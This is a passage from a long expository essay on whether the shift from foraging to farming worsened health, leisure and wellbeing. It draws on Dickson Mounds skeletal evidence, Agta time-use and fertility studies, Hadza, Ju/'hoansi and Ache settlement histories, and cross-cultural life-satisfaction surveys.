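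Missing burials are a more serious worry. People who moved between camps may have buried some infants elsewhere. Children under five make up 26% of the earlier burials and 38% of the farmers' burials. The earlier share would also be 38% if about 65 small children were missing in addition to the 91 that excavators found. This is possible, but it would mean that about two in five of the earlier people's small children are absent from the site.

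The adult ages are the weakest part of the life tables. They show nobody living past sixty, though Hadza foragers who reach adulthood often live into their seventies. Methods for estimating age from adult skeletons tend to underestimate the ages of old people, so both life expectancies are probably too low.

### Replies and later tests

Goodman and Cohen rejected the conclusion that skeletons can't show whether health rose or fell. Goodman's reply, *On the Interpretation of Health from Skeletal Remains* (1993), defended reading several markers together, alongside evidence of how people lived. One ambiguous marker proves little, but at Dickson Mounds infection, enamel defects and pitted skulls all increased as people crowded together and narrowed their diet. Crowding and narrow diets cause such problems in living populations.

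Cohen's replies, in 1994 and 1997, added evidence from sources other than cemeteries. Studies suggest that late foragers and early cereal farmers got less food energy from an hour's work than earlier hunters of large game. This makes a decline in health more plausible in general, but it is not evidence about Illinois.

The paradox also suggests a test. If marks belong mainly to hardy survivors, marked people should live at least as long as unmarked ones. Goodman compared ages at death in the sample of 111 adults and adolescents by the number of periods of disrupted enamel growth between the ages of three and a half and seven:

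| | No disruption | One | Two or three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 31.6 years | 34.7 | none |
| Transition generations | 36.6 years | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| Maize farmers | 37.5 years | 30.2 | 21.8 |

Among the farmers, people with early disruption died much younger. The last figure rests on only seven people, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be chance. Among the foragers, people with early disruption died later, but that difference comes from 20 people and could easily be chance.

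This counts against the idea that marked farmers were unusually tough, but it doesn't fully resolve the paradox. In the invented downstream village, some of the marked adults were weak as children and would have died of the fever upstream, and they might well die young too. Marks can therefore go with frailty within a village and still be more common in the healthier of two villages.

Researchers now often use survival analysis, which estimates the risk of death at each age for people with and without a mark. A common version assumes that

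risk with the mark at age t = risk without it at age t × e^β

where a β above zero means that marked people die sooner. McFadden and colleagues review the results, which vary. Among Ancestral Puebloans, in the American Southwest, people with enamel defects had a higher risk of death. Among children in medieval Ireland, those with more markers lived longer. In medieval London, the anthropologist Sharon DeWitte found that people whose bone infections were still active died earlier than their peers, while those with healed infections died later.

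The London result matters for Dickson Mounds because Lallo and colleagues graded infections by severity without separating active infections from healed ones. Among the farmers, adults with severe shinbone infections died at 29.3 on average, compared with 33.5 for all adults, which suggests that many of the severe infections were harmful rather than signs of recovery. Still, some of the people counted in the 67% figure may have recovered from their infections.

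McFadden and colleagues do not consider the paradox solved. They recommend computer simulations in which imaginary people are born, fall ill and die under rules the researcher sets. Running many versions would show which combinations of birth rates, frailty and disease produce the same skeletal remains, and so which conclusions about health the bones can support.

### What survives

The rise in childhood illness is the most secure finding. The farmers' extra enamel defects could be a sign of better survival only if many more small children died among the earlier people, too quickly for defects to form. There is no sign of this in the burials. Even if we assume, in the farmers' favor, that their population grew by 2% a year, the corrected share of their newborns who died before five is about the same as the uncorrected share among the earlier people. Only a large number of infants missing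 from the burials could reverse the comparison.

The increase in bone infection is also probably real, given its size and its appearance in children, men and women. It is weaker evidence of deadly disease, since infections that reach the bone are usually slow. Life expectancy probably fell as well, but the figure of seven or eight years is unreliable. The evidence on adults is weak. Lallo and colleagues reported that people over twenty died about six years younger in the farming period, but in Goodman's smaller sample the average age at death was 33.0 for foragers, 33.3 for the transition generations and 31.6 for farmers.

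Some farmers seem to have escaped most of the harm. Those with no enamel disruption between the ages of three and a half and seven lived about as long as anyone at the site. Goodman favors the explanation that status differences were greatest in this period, and that higher-status families protected their members both in childhood and later. He doesn't rule out lasting damage from early illness, and 17 such farmers are too few to separate the two explanations.

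Enamel forms in childhood, so, like height, it can't show how the change affected people who were already adults. The transition generations fared somewhat worse as children than the foragers had, and the farmers after 1200 fared worst, so childhood conditions did not improve once the new economy had settled in, at least by 1300, when the series ends. The farmers may still have valued other things about the new economy. According to the Illinois State Museum, Mississippian farming, the kind practised here, brought a more settled life and a steadier food supply, but also more tooth decay. Parents may also have valued having more children, if enough of them survived.

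### Elsewhere in the Americas

In 2002 the economist Richard Steckel and Jerome Rose, of the Dickson Mounds team, published *The Backbone of History*, a much wider survey of more than 12,000 skeletons from the Western Hemisphere. It scored health from 0 to 100 using seven conditions of bones and teeth. Average scores fell over the millennia before Columbus, and people who lived in large settlements and depended on crops generally scored lower than mobile foragers. Some of the healthiest and some of the least healthy groups in the survey lived before 1492.

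The score partly meets Wood's objection by counting life expectancy as well as marks on the skeleton, but it still treats a healed mark as lost health. McFadden and colleagues add that few researchers adopted it and that it works poorly on incomplete skeletons. The broad decline across the hemisphere is therefore less certain than it appears from the number of skeletons. Moes and Blatt, in *Linear Enamel Hypoplasia in Permanent Dentition of Children in the Late Archaic*, cite Dickson Mounds as a clear case of stress rising with maize but warn that the trend is not universal.

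## Agta foragers who take up farm work: more births, more deaths, less leisure

Researchers can measure how many children living women bear and how long they work each day, which the bones from Dickson Mounds do not show. The Agta are foragers in the northern Philippines, and about a thousand of them live in Palanan, a remote municipality on the coast of Luzon. They spear fish, hunt and gather, and to varying degrees also grow crops, trade and work for wages. Some live in settled camps with permanent houses and perhaps a well or a church, and others in small camps of temporary shelters, where the residents change often.

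### One people, many camps

Comparisons between foraging and farming peoples usually involve groups that also differ in climate, diseases, customs and ancestry. Life expectancy also varies widely among foragers. Page and French, in *Reconstructing prehistoric demography*, put the median life expectancy at birth across recent foraging peoples at 25.9 years, with a range from 16 to 50. A farming people with a life expectancy of 30 would compare well with some foragers but poorly with the Hadza (34) or the forest Ache (37). Page and French add that foraging populations are often so small that a few chance births or deaths can shift their birth and death rates.

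Comparing Agta camps within one municipality removes most of these differences. The camps share ancestry, climate and farming neighbours, and households often move between them. If people in settled camps are sicker, their way of living is a more likely cause than it would be if we were comparing Tanzanian foragers with Indonesian farmers.

Nobody assigned families to camps at random, though. Some camps do more farm work than others, largely because they are closer to farms and their residents are more interested in it. A family with a sick child might settle near the town to reach the hospital, which would make settled camps look unhealthier than they are. People near the town also meet more outsiders, and so are exposed to more infections, whether or not they farm.

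### Where the leisure went

Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019), in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta*, recorded what 359 people in ten camps were doing between March and August 2014, making four rounds of each camp a day in daylight. If someone was away, they asked the others where that person was and checked the answer later. This produced 10,706 observations, about 30 per person.

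Here is how the 142 adults among them spent their days, with the shares converted into hours on the assumption of twelve hours of daylight:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside the camp | 17% (2.1 hours) | 41% (4.9 hours) |
| Domestic chores | 28% (3.3 hours) | 20% (2.4 hours) |
| Childcare | 20% (2.3 hours) | 5% (0.6 hours) |
| Leisure | 36% (4.3 hours) | 34% (4.1 hours) |

Men and women had about the same amount of leisure, which included resting, playing, socialising and daytime sleep. Adults spent most of it near other adults, about half of whom were not relatives.

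In some camps, the only work people did outside camp was fishing, hunting and gathering. At the other extreme, 80% of outside work was something else, mostly farm labour, with some collecting of goods such as rattan to sell. Dyble and colleagues fitted a line through the ten camps. It implies that people in a camp at that extreme did 1.6 more hours of outside work a day, and had 1.8 fewer hours of leisure, than people in a camp that only foraged. With only ten camps, the estimate is imprecise, and the true loss of leisure could be anything from about ten minutes to more than three hours a day.

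Women account for most of the change. Their leisure fell by about 2.7 hours a day between the extremes, and a second model that adjusted for age and for having a child under two also found a loss. Women in the farm-working camps therefore almost certainly had less leisure. For men the estimated loss was about 50 minutes, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of nearly three hours to a gain of more than an hour.

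Dyble and colleagues suggest several reasons why the extra work fell on women. Spearfishing and hunting take years to learn, whereas a woman can plant or harvest rice about as well as a man. Agta customs about who does what may apply less strictly to farm work. Men already spent 41% of the day on outside work and may have had little rest left to give up.

Girls in settled camps also worked more, according to *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks* (Page, Migliano and colleagues, 2022). The study followed 78 small children and found that sisters and grandmothers did more of the childcare there, while male relatives did less. An older article from Cultural Survival, which campaigns for indigenous peoples, also reports that Agta women living near farming communities had heavier workloads, ate less protein and ate a narrower range of forest plants.

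### The "original affluent society"

In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called foragers the "original affluent society". He argued that they needed to work only two to four hours a day because, without markets, they were not tempted to work longer for more goods. Until then, many scholars had assumed that foragers worked endlessly just to survive.

Critics replied that Sahlins had very little data and that foragers vary widely in how much they work. Many go hungry for part of the year. Much of their food also needs long preparation in camp, which a count of hours spent hunting and gathering leaves out.

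How much the Agta worked depends on what counts as work. Adults averaged 3.5 hours a day of work outside the camp, which is within Sahlins's range. The total rises to 6.4 hours with chores and 7.8 with childcare, or about 55 hours a week. So even people in the foraging camps were not idle, if cooking, mending and minding children count as work.

Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, counted all these kinds of work. They combined 45,019 observations of 863 adults in eight small societies, made by researchers who visited people at random times between 1972 and 1987 and noted what they were doing. Men who did no work for sale or wages worked about 45 to 47 hours a week, and men who did only commercial work worked 10 to 15 hours more. Women worked about 53 hours whether or not their work was commercial. Among these societies and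 14 industrialised countries, the Efe of central Africa, the closest of the eight to full-time foragers, worked the second-fewest hours.

This partly supports Sahlins, but the study compares market work with all subsistence work, including growing one's own food, so it doesn't test the effect of a move to farming. The extra hours also fell on men, the reverse of the Agta pattern. The two findings can both be right. Agta women had spent little time on outside work, and the farm work was added to chores that did not shrink. In the eight societies, commercial work may have replaced some of women's other work, but few women there did mainly commercial work, so the estimate for women is weak.

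Neither study has evidence that people gained free time as they left subsistence foraging. The long working hours of industrial Britain therefore added to an earlier increase in work, at least in places where farming had reduced people's leisure as it did for the Agta.

### More births and more burials

Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, tested the blood of 345 Agta. Settled people had more viral infections and more parasitic worms, even though they were more likely to get medical treatment when they fell ill. The death rate for children of mothers in permanent camps was 63% higher than for those of mothers in temporary camps. Still, women who settled or cultivated crops had more births and more surviving children.

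*Demography of grandmothering* (Page, Dyble and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a woman who lived through her childbearing years at the birth rates of 2014 would have had 7.7 children if she was settled and 6.6 if she was mobile. (The paper also gives 7.7 for the whole population, so at least one of these figures must be slightly off.) Agta women have their children over about 18 years, so shortening the average gap between births from 3.2 years to 2.7 is enough to produce the extra child.

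Suppose that 75% of mobile mothers' children survive and 68% of settled mothers' children do. The second figure is invented, but the first is close to what Page and colleagues recorded in their census, where 161 women reported 632 living children and 210 dead ones.

| | Mobile mother | Settled mother |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Share of children who survive | 75% | 68% |
| Surviving children | 4.95 | 5.24 |
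| Children who die | 1.65 | 2.46 |

On average, settled mothers raise 6% more children than mobile mothers and lose 49% more. If child deaths occur at random across families, about 15% of mobile mothers would never lose a child, compared with 5% of settled mothers.

Settling spreads in this example because children who grow up in settled camps mostly stay settled, and there are slightly more of them each generation. If 5% of a population were settled and nobody switched between settled and mobile life, a 6% advantage per generation would make settled people half the population after about 52 generations, or some 1,500 years. This would happen even if no one preferred settled life, and whether or not the mothers knew that they were losing more children than their mobile cousins.

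The advantage depends on how many more children die. Settled mothers come out ahead only if

settled survival ÷ mobile survival > 6.6 ÷ 7.7 ≈ 0.86

If 75% of mobile children survive, settled mothers have more surviving children than mobile mothers only if more than 64% of settled children survive. The measured 63% rise in the death rate would raise deaths from 25% to 41%, leaving a settled mother with 4.6 surviving children, compared with 4.95 for a mobile mother. With a rise that large, settled mothers would have more surviving children only if fewer than about 18% of mobile children died. Among the Agta as a whole, between 34% and 39% of children die before the age of fifteen.

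So the published figures don't fit together if we simply multiply them. One likely reason is that the death rates compare types of camp, while the birth rates compare mobile with settled mothers. Page and colleagues estimated the number of surviving children separately, without this multiplication. But the gain in surviving children was probably small, and with slightly worse disease it could have been a loss.

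High birth rates don't guarantee population growth. An earlier article from Cultural Survival describes an Agta population whose women had 7.3 children each by age 45. Yet 46% of children died, life expectancy at birth was 22 years, and the population was shrinking by 0.3% a year, presumably because many women died before they had finished having children.

The pattern among the Palanan Agta seems fairly common elsewhere. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reviews societies that have not yet shifted to small families, and concludes that having many births often lowers each child's chance of survival, but rarely by enough to leave parents with fewer living children.

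The link between farming and births is less consistent across societies. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024) compared 10,250 women in 27 societies. Peoples classed as farmers did not have more children than those classed as foragers. The estimates were 4.1 births per woman for intensive farmers, 5.6 for small-scale gardeners and 4.6 for foragers, with wide margins of error. Within societies, women who did more farming did have more children, but only about a third of a birth more for a typical difference in farming. The link was stronger among foragers and gardeners than among established farmers, and in some societies it was weak. Schooling had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

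This supports using the Agta to think about prehistory, because the link is clearest among people at the start of the change. It also means that farming alone does not raise births. Food, work, how far women have to carry small children, and weaning customs all matter, and they differ from place to place.

### Births in the first farming villages

Researchers can use cemeteries to test, roughly, whether the same thing happened when farming began. The number of births affects the ages of the dead in a cemetery. This made the Dickson Mounds life tables hard to interpret, but it also lets researchers estimate births from those ages.

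The French demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel used data from about 200 cemeteries to calculate what share of the skeletons aged five and over were aged 5 to 19. He left out younger children because their bones decay and people often buried them elsewhere. The share rose sharply after farming arrived. Wells and Stock report that in the Levant this corresponds to an increase from about 4.5 births per woman to ten. This kind of rise in births, followed by a rise in deaths, is called the Neolithic demographic transition.

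An average of ten births is close to the highest ever recorded for any population, so the figure is probably too high. The method also assumes that death rates among older children and teenagers did not rise much. If a new disease killed many ten-year-olds, their deaths would look partly like a rise in births. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because villages did grow and similar signals appear on several continents.

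If births did more than double, child survival could have fallen by half without reducing the number of children who grew up. Early farmers could then have been sicker, and probably a little shorter, even as the number of children in their villages grew.

### Why growth ate the gains

Population growth cannot continue for long on limited land, as the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798. Suppose that a new crop doubles the food a valley can produce. Its thousand people now have twice as much each, so they marry earlier and lose fewer children, and the population grows. At 1% a year, it reaches two thousand after 70 years, and each person has only as much food as people had before the new crop. Births and deaths then balance again, and the lasting effect of the crop is a larger population.

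In a population that has stopped growing, births equal deaths, which ties the length of life directly to the birth rate:

life expectancy at birth = 1 ÷ yearly births per person

In a population that isn't growing, life expectancy is 33 years if there are 30 births a year for every thousand people, and 25 years if there are 40. So if farming permanently raised the birth rate, lives had to become shorter once growth stopped, whatever people ate.

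While the population grows, a settled mother loses more children but also has more living ones. Once growth stops, the average woman has only about two children who become parents themselves. If she has 6.6 births, between four and five of her children die before becoming parents, and if she has 7.7, between five and six do. Later generations could therefore have had the extra births and deaths of the transition generations without the larger surviving families that made up for them. Real populations grew slowly and unevenly, with long expansions into new land and occasional collapses, so most generations were probably somewhere between these two cases.

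In this simple version of Malthus's story, the transition generations should have enjoyed a period of plenty. The skeletons from Dickson Mounds show no sign of one, perhaps because there was little extra food. In 2011 the economist Samuel Bowles estimated how much food energy people produced per hour of work, counting the labour of growing, storing and processing grain. He concluded that the first farmers' cereals yielded no more per hour than wild foods. Dyble and colleagues cite his work as a reason to look for other explanations of why people took up farming, such as changes in the environment, population or property.

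Bowles had to use recent foragers and hand-tool farmers to estimate yields thousands of years ago, so his numbers are uncertain. But if they are even roughly right, it is hard to explain the spread of farming simply by better living standards. Higher birth rates would explain much of it, since a village with more children can clear more fields and outnumber its neighbours.

The death rates of recent foragers give some idea of what the first farmers were giving up. In most foraging peoples, according to Page and French, only 45 to 55% of children reach fifteen. Those who reach 45 live about 20 more years on average, though in one Agta group they lived only about 14 more. Foragers therefore already lost many children before farming, though farming could make these losses worse.

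### How far the Agta resemble early farmers

Agta foraging depends partly on farming. In the four camps with records, people traded or sold 28% of their wild food by weight, including half of the meat and fish. A kilo of meat bought about 1.4 kilos of rice, which had roughly two and a half times the calories of the meat. Trading fish for rice gave three and a half times the calories. Foragers with no farming neighbours could not have made this exchange and might have had to work longer for the same food. The difference in leisure between foragers and farmers may therefore have been smaller when farming began than it is among the Agta.

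Agta farm work also differs from that of the first farmers. Few Agta own rice fields, so most work on other people's land, and the owners keep part of what they produce. The first farmers could eat everything they grew. But irrigated rice in Palanan gives up to three crops a year and yields far more than the earliest cereals did. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

The timing of the study may also make foraging look better than it is. Dyble and colleagues observed the camps in mostly dry, hot months, when the rivers were calm and clear enough for fishing. The farms needed workers throughout the study. The heaviest rains and the typhoons come between August and November, when foragers might have rested less or gone hungry. A year-round study could find a smaller gap between foragers and farm workers.

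### Why people adopt a life they may not prefer

Other people have changed the options open to Agta families who take up farm work. Spanish colonial officials, and later governments and missions, pressed the Agta to settle and farm. Their neighbours have long called their way of life lazy. The Agta also report that hunting and fishing bring in less than they used to, as outsiders use the same forests and rivers.

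The change went further among the Agta of Casiguran, to the south. Headland (1986), in *Why foragers do not become farmers*, drew on fieldwork there between 1962 and 1984. Game had declined and outsiders had moved in, until the Agta could no longer live by hunting and were changing their economy to survive. After new roads and deforestation, one group of fewer than 300 people went from hunting in the forest to landless labour in villages in less than fifty years. The number of Casiguran Agta working in fields therefore does not show that they preferred fields to forest.

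Prehistoric people faced a similar trap without any colonial government. Farming supports more people on the same land, so a village that had grown tenfold could not return to wild food unless most of its members left or died. Even if a grandmother remembered an easier life and convinced the whole village, they would still have had to plant in the spring. Her grandchildren could only farm or go hungry, although nobody in her generation had chosen that for them.

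Adults in Palanan still had some alternatives to farm work. In 2014 most camps got food from the rivers and the forest, and some did no farm work at all. Some camps did more farm work than others partly because their residents were more interested in it, so some of the women with less leisure had probably decided that the rice was worth the lost time. We can't tell from time records how many did, or how many would have gone back to fishing if the catch had been better.

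## What foragers said and chose when farming or settlement was offered

The Agta time records show how people spent their days, but not whether they thought the rice was worth the lost leisure. There is more direct evidence for some other foraging peoples. In the twentieth century, officials, missionaries and neighbours offered them a settled life, sometimes several times, and outsiders recorded how they responded and some of what they said.

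### The Hadza

The Hadza live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. McDowell (1981), in *A Brief History of Mang'ola Hadza*, put their number at 800 to 1,000. He worked with the roughly 160 who lived around Mangola, where the authorities tried three times to settle them.

In 1939 the British put a game scout in charge of a Hadza settlement. He abused his position, and the Hadza left within a year. In 1964 and 1965 the district authorities of newly independent Tanzania used force to settle the Hadza. Two lorries with armed police collected families from their camps and drove them to the town of Karatu, where some slipped away and walked home. The rest went on to the village of Yaeda Chini. Food and clothing were adequate, but the people lived crowded together with bad sanitation. Many fell ill and a significant number died, probably of chest infections and diarrhoea. One elder described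 losing first one grandchild and then another. The Hadza from Mangola decided together to leave and were home by early 1966.

The third attempt began with Matina Majui, a Hadza elder who was doing seasonal farm work at Endamaghay in 1971 and tried to persuade others to settle there. The district liked the idea and paid for twelve houses, a school, a dispensary, piped water and a grinding machine. It also sent a tractor every year. But the harvest fell from about 50 bags of grain in 1972 to about 10 in 1974. In early 1975, with the next crop still unripe, the District Commissioner told the villagers that food aid would stop because their farming had succeeded. Then drought destroyed the crop. In May another district office announced that it would prosecute any Hadza who hunted with a bow and poisoned arrows, although a presidential licence allowed them to hunt. Almost everyone left that year.

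McDowell disagreed with the many people who concluded that the Hadza simply refused to develop, and later events support him. In January 1980 the Mangola Hadza asked for government help to start a farming village at a site they had chosen, where they could live apart from other peoples and still hunt. Officials refused because nobody could irrigate the land. That autumn the whole group assembled at a second site and asked the District Commissioner for tools and for food to last until their farms produced some. Their returns to the bush are therefore strong evidence that they disliked Yaeda Chini and Endamaghay, but weak evidence that they disliked farming.

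McDowell was recommending another scheme to a ministry and a district office, so he had a reason to present the Hadza as willing. The requests are also hard to read as a free preference for farming, because foraging around Mangola had become much harder. By 1978 more than 6,800 people lived in the ward, with about 25,000 cattle. Farmers and charcoal burners had cleared large stands of the trees whose berries fed the Hadza from December to February, and game was disappearing. Most Mangola Hadza already worked on other people's farms from August to October. They seem to have wanted whatever mixture of farming and foraging gave the best and safest living, on land that nobody could take from them.

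For the Hadza, foraging still offered more than settlement. *Dietary Transitions and Health Outcomes in Four Populations*, a systematic review, reports that most Hadza were foraging again by 1979. The journalist Michael Finkel spent two weeks in a remote camp some forty years after the government tried to settle them. The children there told him they had no interest in school, because if they went they would never learn to survive in the bush, and outside it they could expect to become maids or labourers. Richard Baalow, one of the first Hadza to attend school and an unofficial spokesman for his people, wanted the children in classrooms, legal protection for the land, and jobs for Hadza as guides and park rangers.

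These views conflict less than they seem to. The children compared life in the bush with jobs at the bottom of the Tanzanian labour market, while Baalow expected the bush to disappear, since the Hadza had lost perhaps 90% of their land in a century.

### The Ju/'hoansi

The Ju/'hoansi, a branch of the !Kung, live on both sides of the border between Botswana and Namibia. In 1963, when the anthropologist Richard Lee began fieldwork in the Dobe area of Botswana, 466 of them lived there. According to Cultural Survival's *Progress or Poverty?*, about three-quarters lived in camps that depended mainly on wild food, and the others lived at their neighbours' cattle posts. Most of the men had herded cattle and many had planted crops, so they had a fair idea of the alternatives to foraging.

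Foragers disagreed about life in the bush. Lee, in *Perceptions and Directions of Social Change*, recalls that many people in the 1960s said they loved the bush, where they could always find food and live as they pleased. About as many feared and disliked it, though this is Lee's impression and not a count. One man said the bush was hunger, and another said it was heat and thirst. Over time, more people took the second view, and they wanted money, donkeys, goats and cattle.

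Foragers who wanted these things had trouble getting them. Rain was unreliable, and among those who planted, only half succeeded with sorghum and about a third with maize. Sharing was also an obstacle, because people in a foraging camp divide food at once among everyone present, including visitors, while a farmer has to hold back seed and breeding stock.

Lee describes how two men at the same waterhole dealt with visiting relatives. Debe built up a small herd, but whenever meat was scarce his relatives came to stay and he slaughtered another goat for them. After several years he got rid of the remaining animals, saying the responsibility was too heavy. Bo gave his relatives one good meal, a place by the fire and some tobacco, and sent them home in the morning. He kept his six cows, but people called him stingy and muttered that he had learned sorcery. In 1970 he sold everything and moved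 to Namibia.

Parents were just as practical about the first school, which opened in 1973. None of the 60 or so school-age Ju/'hoan children enrolled. The fees and compulsory uniform were expensive, and families would have had to spend eight months a year in a village with too little wild food nearby. The schoolmaster also beat pupils, and the school banned their language. After the government began to offer scholarships, more than 70 children enrolled in the area's two schools. Absenteeism stayed at 40 to 60% at the first school into the 1990s but was low at the second, where the headmaster brought Ju/'hoan culture into the lessons. Some of the apparent resistance to schooling was therefore specific to the first school.

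By 1980 several families had done well. Lee's friend /Xashe, whose father had welcomed Lee in 1963, lived with his brothers and sister in a village of solid mud-walled houses, with 19 cattle and 60 goats. Yet he told Lee that Dobe now had too many people, animals and things, and that everyone argued all the time. He sometimes wondered whether they would have been better off staying as they were when Lee first came.

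/Xashe is close to an ideal witness because he had been an adult under both ways of life, had prospered under the new one, and was talking to a friend of seventeen years. But he was gloomier than usual that day, and he kept his cattle. He missed the way people used to treat each other, which resembles the settled !Kung's complaints about meat and sharing that Gurven and Kaplan report. He did not say that he missed the hunting or the food.

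Conditions for later residents have been mixed. Wild food had fallen to perhaps 30% of the diet by about 2000, partly because wildlife laws restricted hunting. Lee (2013) reports in *The Dobe Ju/'hoansi* that after an outbreak of cattle disease in 1996, the government slaughtered every cow in the district, some 300,000 animals, including the herds that Ju/'hoansi had been building since the 1970s. The owners received compensation, but rebuilding was slow. On the Namibian side, more than a third of the villages sampled in the 1990s were seriously short of food, though pensions, public works and food aid had stabilized conditions by 2010.

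There were gains too. In 2010 Lee visited a woman named Bau, who was then in her seventies. She had been raising two small children in 1963 and then had five more. All seven were alive and living with her, along with most of her 28 grandchildren. In a population with Hadza death rates, all seven children would reach fifteen in only about one in fifty families of that size. Bau is one woman, and her family may have been lucky.

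Staying a forager was not always a free choice either. In 1941 Denys Reitz, South Africa's Minister for Native Affairs, told parliament that his government would leave about twenty "genuine" Bushmen in a park, where they could hunt with bows but not with dogs. "We look upon them as part of the fauna of the country," he said, in a speech that Cultural Survival quotes.

### The Ache

The Ache of Paraguay had the least choice of the three. Outsiders were attacking them in the forest, and contact brought deadly epidemics. They settled on missions or reservations partly to escape being shot. *The Ache and Guarani Thirty Years After Maybury-Lewis and Howe's Report* describes how landowners later felled most of the Atlantic Forest and mechanised soy and wheat replaced it. Anyone who wanted to return to full-time foraging in the 1990s would have had few places to do it.

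In the 1980s, Ache living at the farming settlements still made hunting and gathering trips into the forest. In March 2000 one group, the Kuetuvy Ache, left the Chupa Pou reservation. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, their leaders accused the reservation's leaders of selling timber without control and cutting more forest than people needed to live on. The group moved to the edge of their old homeland, stayed with a Guarani community, and asked the state to expropriate the land for them.

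The group had come out of the forest in the early 1970s, so its older members had known both ways of life as adults or teenagers. They chose a forest, with legal title to it, over a reservation that was losing its trees. They weren't choosing to return to the life of 1970, which had included the raids. Like the Mangola Hadza, they wanted land under their own control where they could still hunt.

Life in the forest also had drawbacks. People there died more often from violence or accidents than they did on the reservations. Karnofsky's *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* quotes an estimate that the Ache worked nearly seventy hours a week in the forest, so they may not have lost much leisure by leaving. Adults there also sometimes killed children, especially orphans.

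### Satisfaction surveys

For *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* (2020), Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues asked 145 Hadza in nine camps and 156 people in a provincial Polish town four questions about their happiness, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The Hadza averaged 5.83, about 1.3 points above the Poles. Older Poles were less happy than younger ones, but age made no difference among the Hadza. The Hadza also scored higher in an earlier pilot that used a three-point scale.

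The Hadza average was also higher than the published averages for twelve other populations, but the gaps varied widely. It was 1.8 points above a Russian sample but only about 0.2 points above samples from the United States and Mexico. It is therefore much safer to conclude that the Hadza were happier than Poles than that they were happier than people in industrial societies.

The survey also left out the Hadza who might have disagreed. The interviewers went to camps and found people through other participants, and anyone who hated camp life could have gone to the villages. Only about 300 of the 1,000 or so Hadza still get most of their calories from wild food, according to *Evidence against the “anomalous-is-bad” stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers*. Blurton Jones (2024), in *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography and Evolutionary Ecology*, estimates that the population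 grew by 1.4 to 1.6% a year in the second half of the twentieth century. At that rate, the 800 to 1,000 Hadza of 1980 would have become roughly 1,350 to 1,850 by 2018, but Frackowiak and colleagues put the number at about 1,200. Although the counts are rough and growth may have slowed, a fair number of people have probably left and no longer appear in any sample of Hadza.

A better comparison would interview people from the same group who left and who stayed. Frackowiak and colleagues cite such a study of the Himba, herders in Namibia, which found that people in remote villages were more satisfied than those who had moved to town. Both groups were more satisfied than a British sample. But the Himba who moved were going from herding to town life, not from foraging to farming.

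For *Happy just because* (2021), Reyes-García, Gallois and colleagues asked 474 adults to rate their lives. The adults belonged to three tropical forest peoples, the Tsimane' in Bolivia, the Baka in Cameroon and the Punan in Indonesian Borneo. The team interviewed them up to four times over a year and collected 1,180 answers.

| Share of answers | Very bad | Not good or fair | Good | Very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
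| Tsimane' | 1.2% | 38.0% | 51.2% | 9.6% |
| Baka | 0.7% | 24.7% | 59.0% | 15.6% |
| Punan | 4.2% | 41.8% | 46.6% | 7.4% |

Reyes-García and colleagues describe these levels as slightly above neutral, which is much less positive than the Hadza result. All three peoples now mix foraging with farming and mostly live in permanent villages, where they began to settle between the 1940s and the 1970s, so the answers come largely from generations that lived through the transition. People usually gave reasons only when they were dissatisfied, most commonly about health, followed by relations with other people. Similar problems drove the Hadza out of Yaeda Chini and made /Xashe doubt his new village.

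The largest of the surveys covers few foragers. For *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents. They had chosen the sites for a study of local knowledge about climate change, and foraging was one of four livelihoods they looked for, along with farming, fishing and herding. Life satisfaction averaged 6.8 out of 10, although most sites had incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Site averages ranged from 5.1 to more than 8. Individual wealth explained only about 5% of the variation between people, while a model that included each person's village explained 35%. People who live off the land with little money can be satisfied with their lives, but how satisfied they are depends heavily on the place. The survey can't show whether foragers are more satisfied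 than farmers.

### Do the answers compare across languages?

The wording of a question can change the results a lot. Galbraith and colleagues compare their average of 6.8 with the Gallup World Poll, in which people place their lives on a ladder. In that poll, no country with an output per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5. But another international survey uses a satisfaction question like theirs, and its latest averages are 1.0 point higher than Gallup's for the same countries. Subtracting a point from 6.8 leaves 5.8, which is still above the poorest countries, but not strikingly. The gap between the two questions also tends to be larger where incomes are low.

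A difference of one point in ten is a tenth of the scale, while the gap between Hadza and Poles is about a fifth of the seven-point scale. Wording alone probably can't explain that gap, but it could explain a good part of it. The Hadza answered in Swahili, which is not their first language, and Finkel reports that their own language has no words for numbers above four. Frackowiak and colleagues also tested whether the four questions worked the same way in both groups, and two didn't. One was more closely tied to overall happiness in one group than in the other, and another drew higher answers from one group at the same level of happiness. The gap remained after they adjusted for this.

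Reyes-García's team spent six months learning the local languages and testing questions before they began. They found that five worded answers worked better than a ten-point scale. They also note that people in some cultures avoid saying they are happy because they think it brings bad luck. Galbraith and colleagues found no sign that visual aids for the number scale changed the averages, but this doesn't establish how people understood the question. Comparisons within one language, such as between neighbouring villages, are much more trustworthy than rankings of peoples.

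### Violence, infanticide and the position of women

Surveys also leave out the dead. Karnofsky, reviewing the claim that foragers lived in a sort of paradise, found that much of it rested on thin sources. He compiled these estimates of violent death:

| | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Murngin (foragers, Australia) | 330 |
| Tiwi (foragers, Australia) | 160 |
| !Kung | 42 |
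| World today | 7.4 to 35.4 |
| United States today | 6.2 to 35.2 |
| Western Europe today | 0.3 to 6.6 |

In a population that isn't growing, the share of deaths caused by violence is the yearly rate of violent death multiplied by life expectancy at birth. With a life expectancy of 33 years, about one Murngin death in nine would have been violent, compared with one in seventy among the !Kung. These figures rest on small numbers. In a population of 1,000, the !Kung rate amounts to one killing every two and a half years, so two or three extra killings in a decade would raise the rate a lot.

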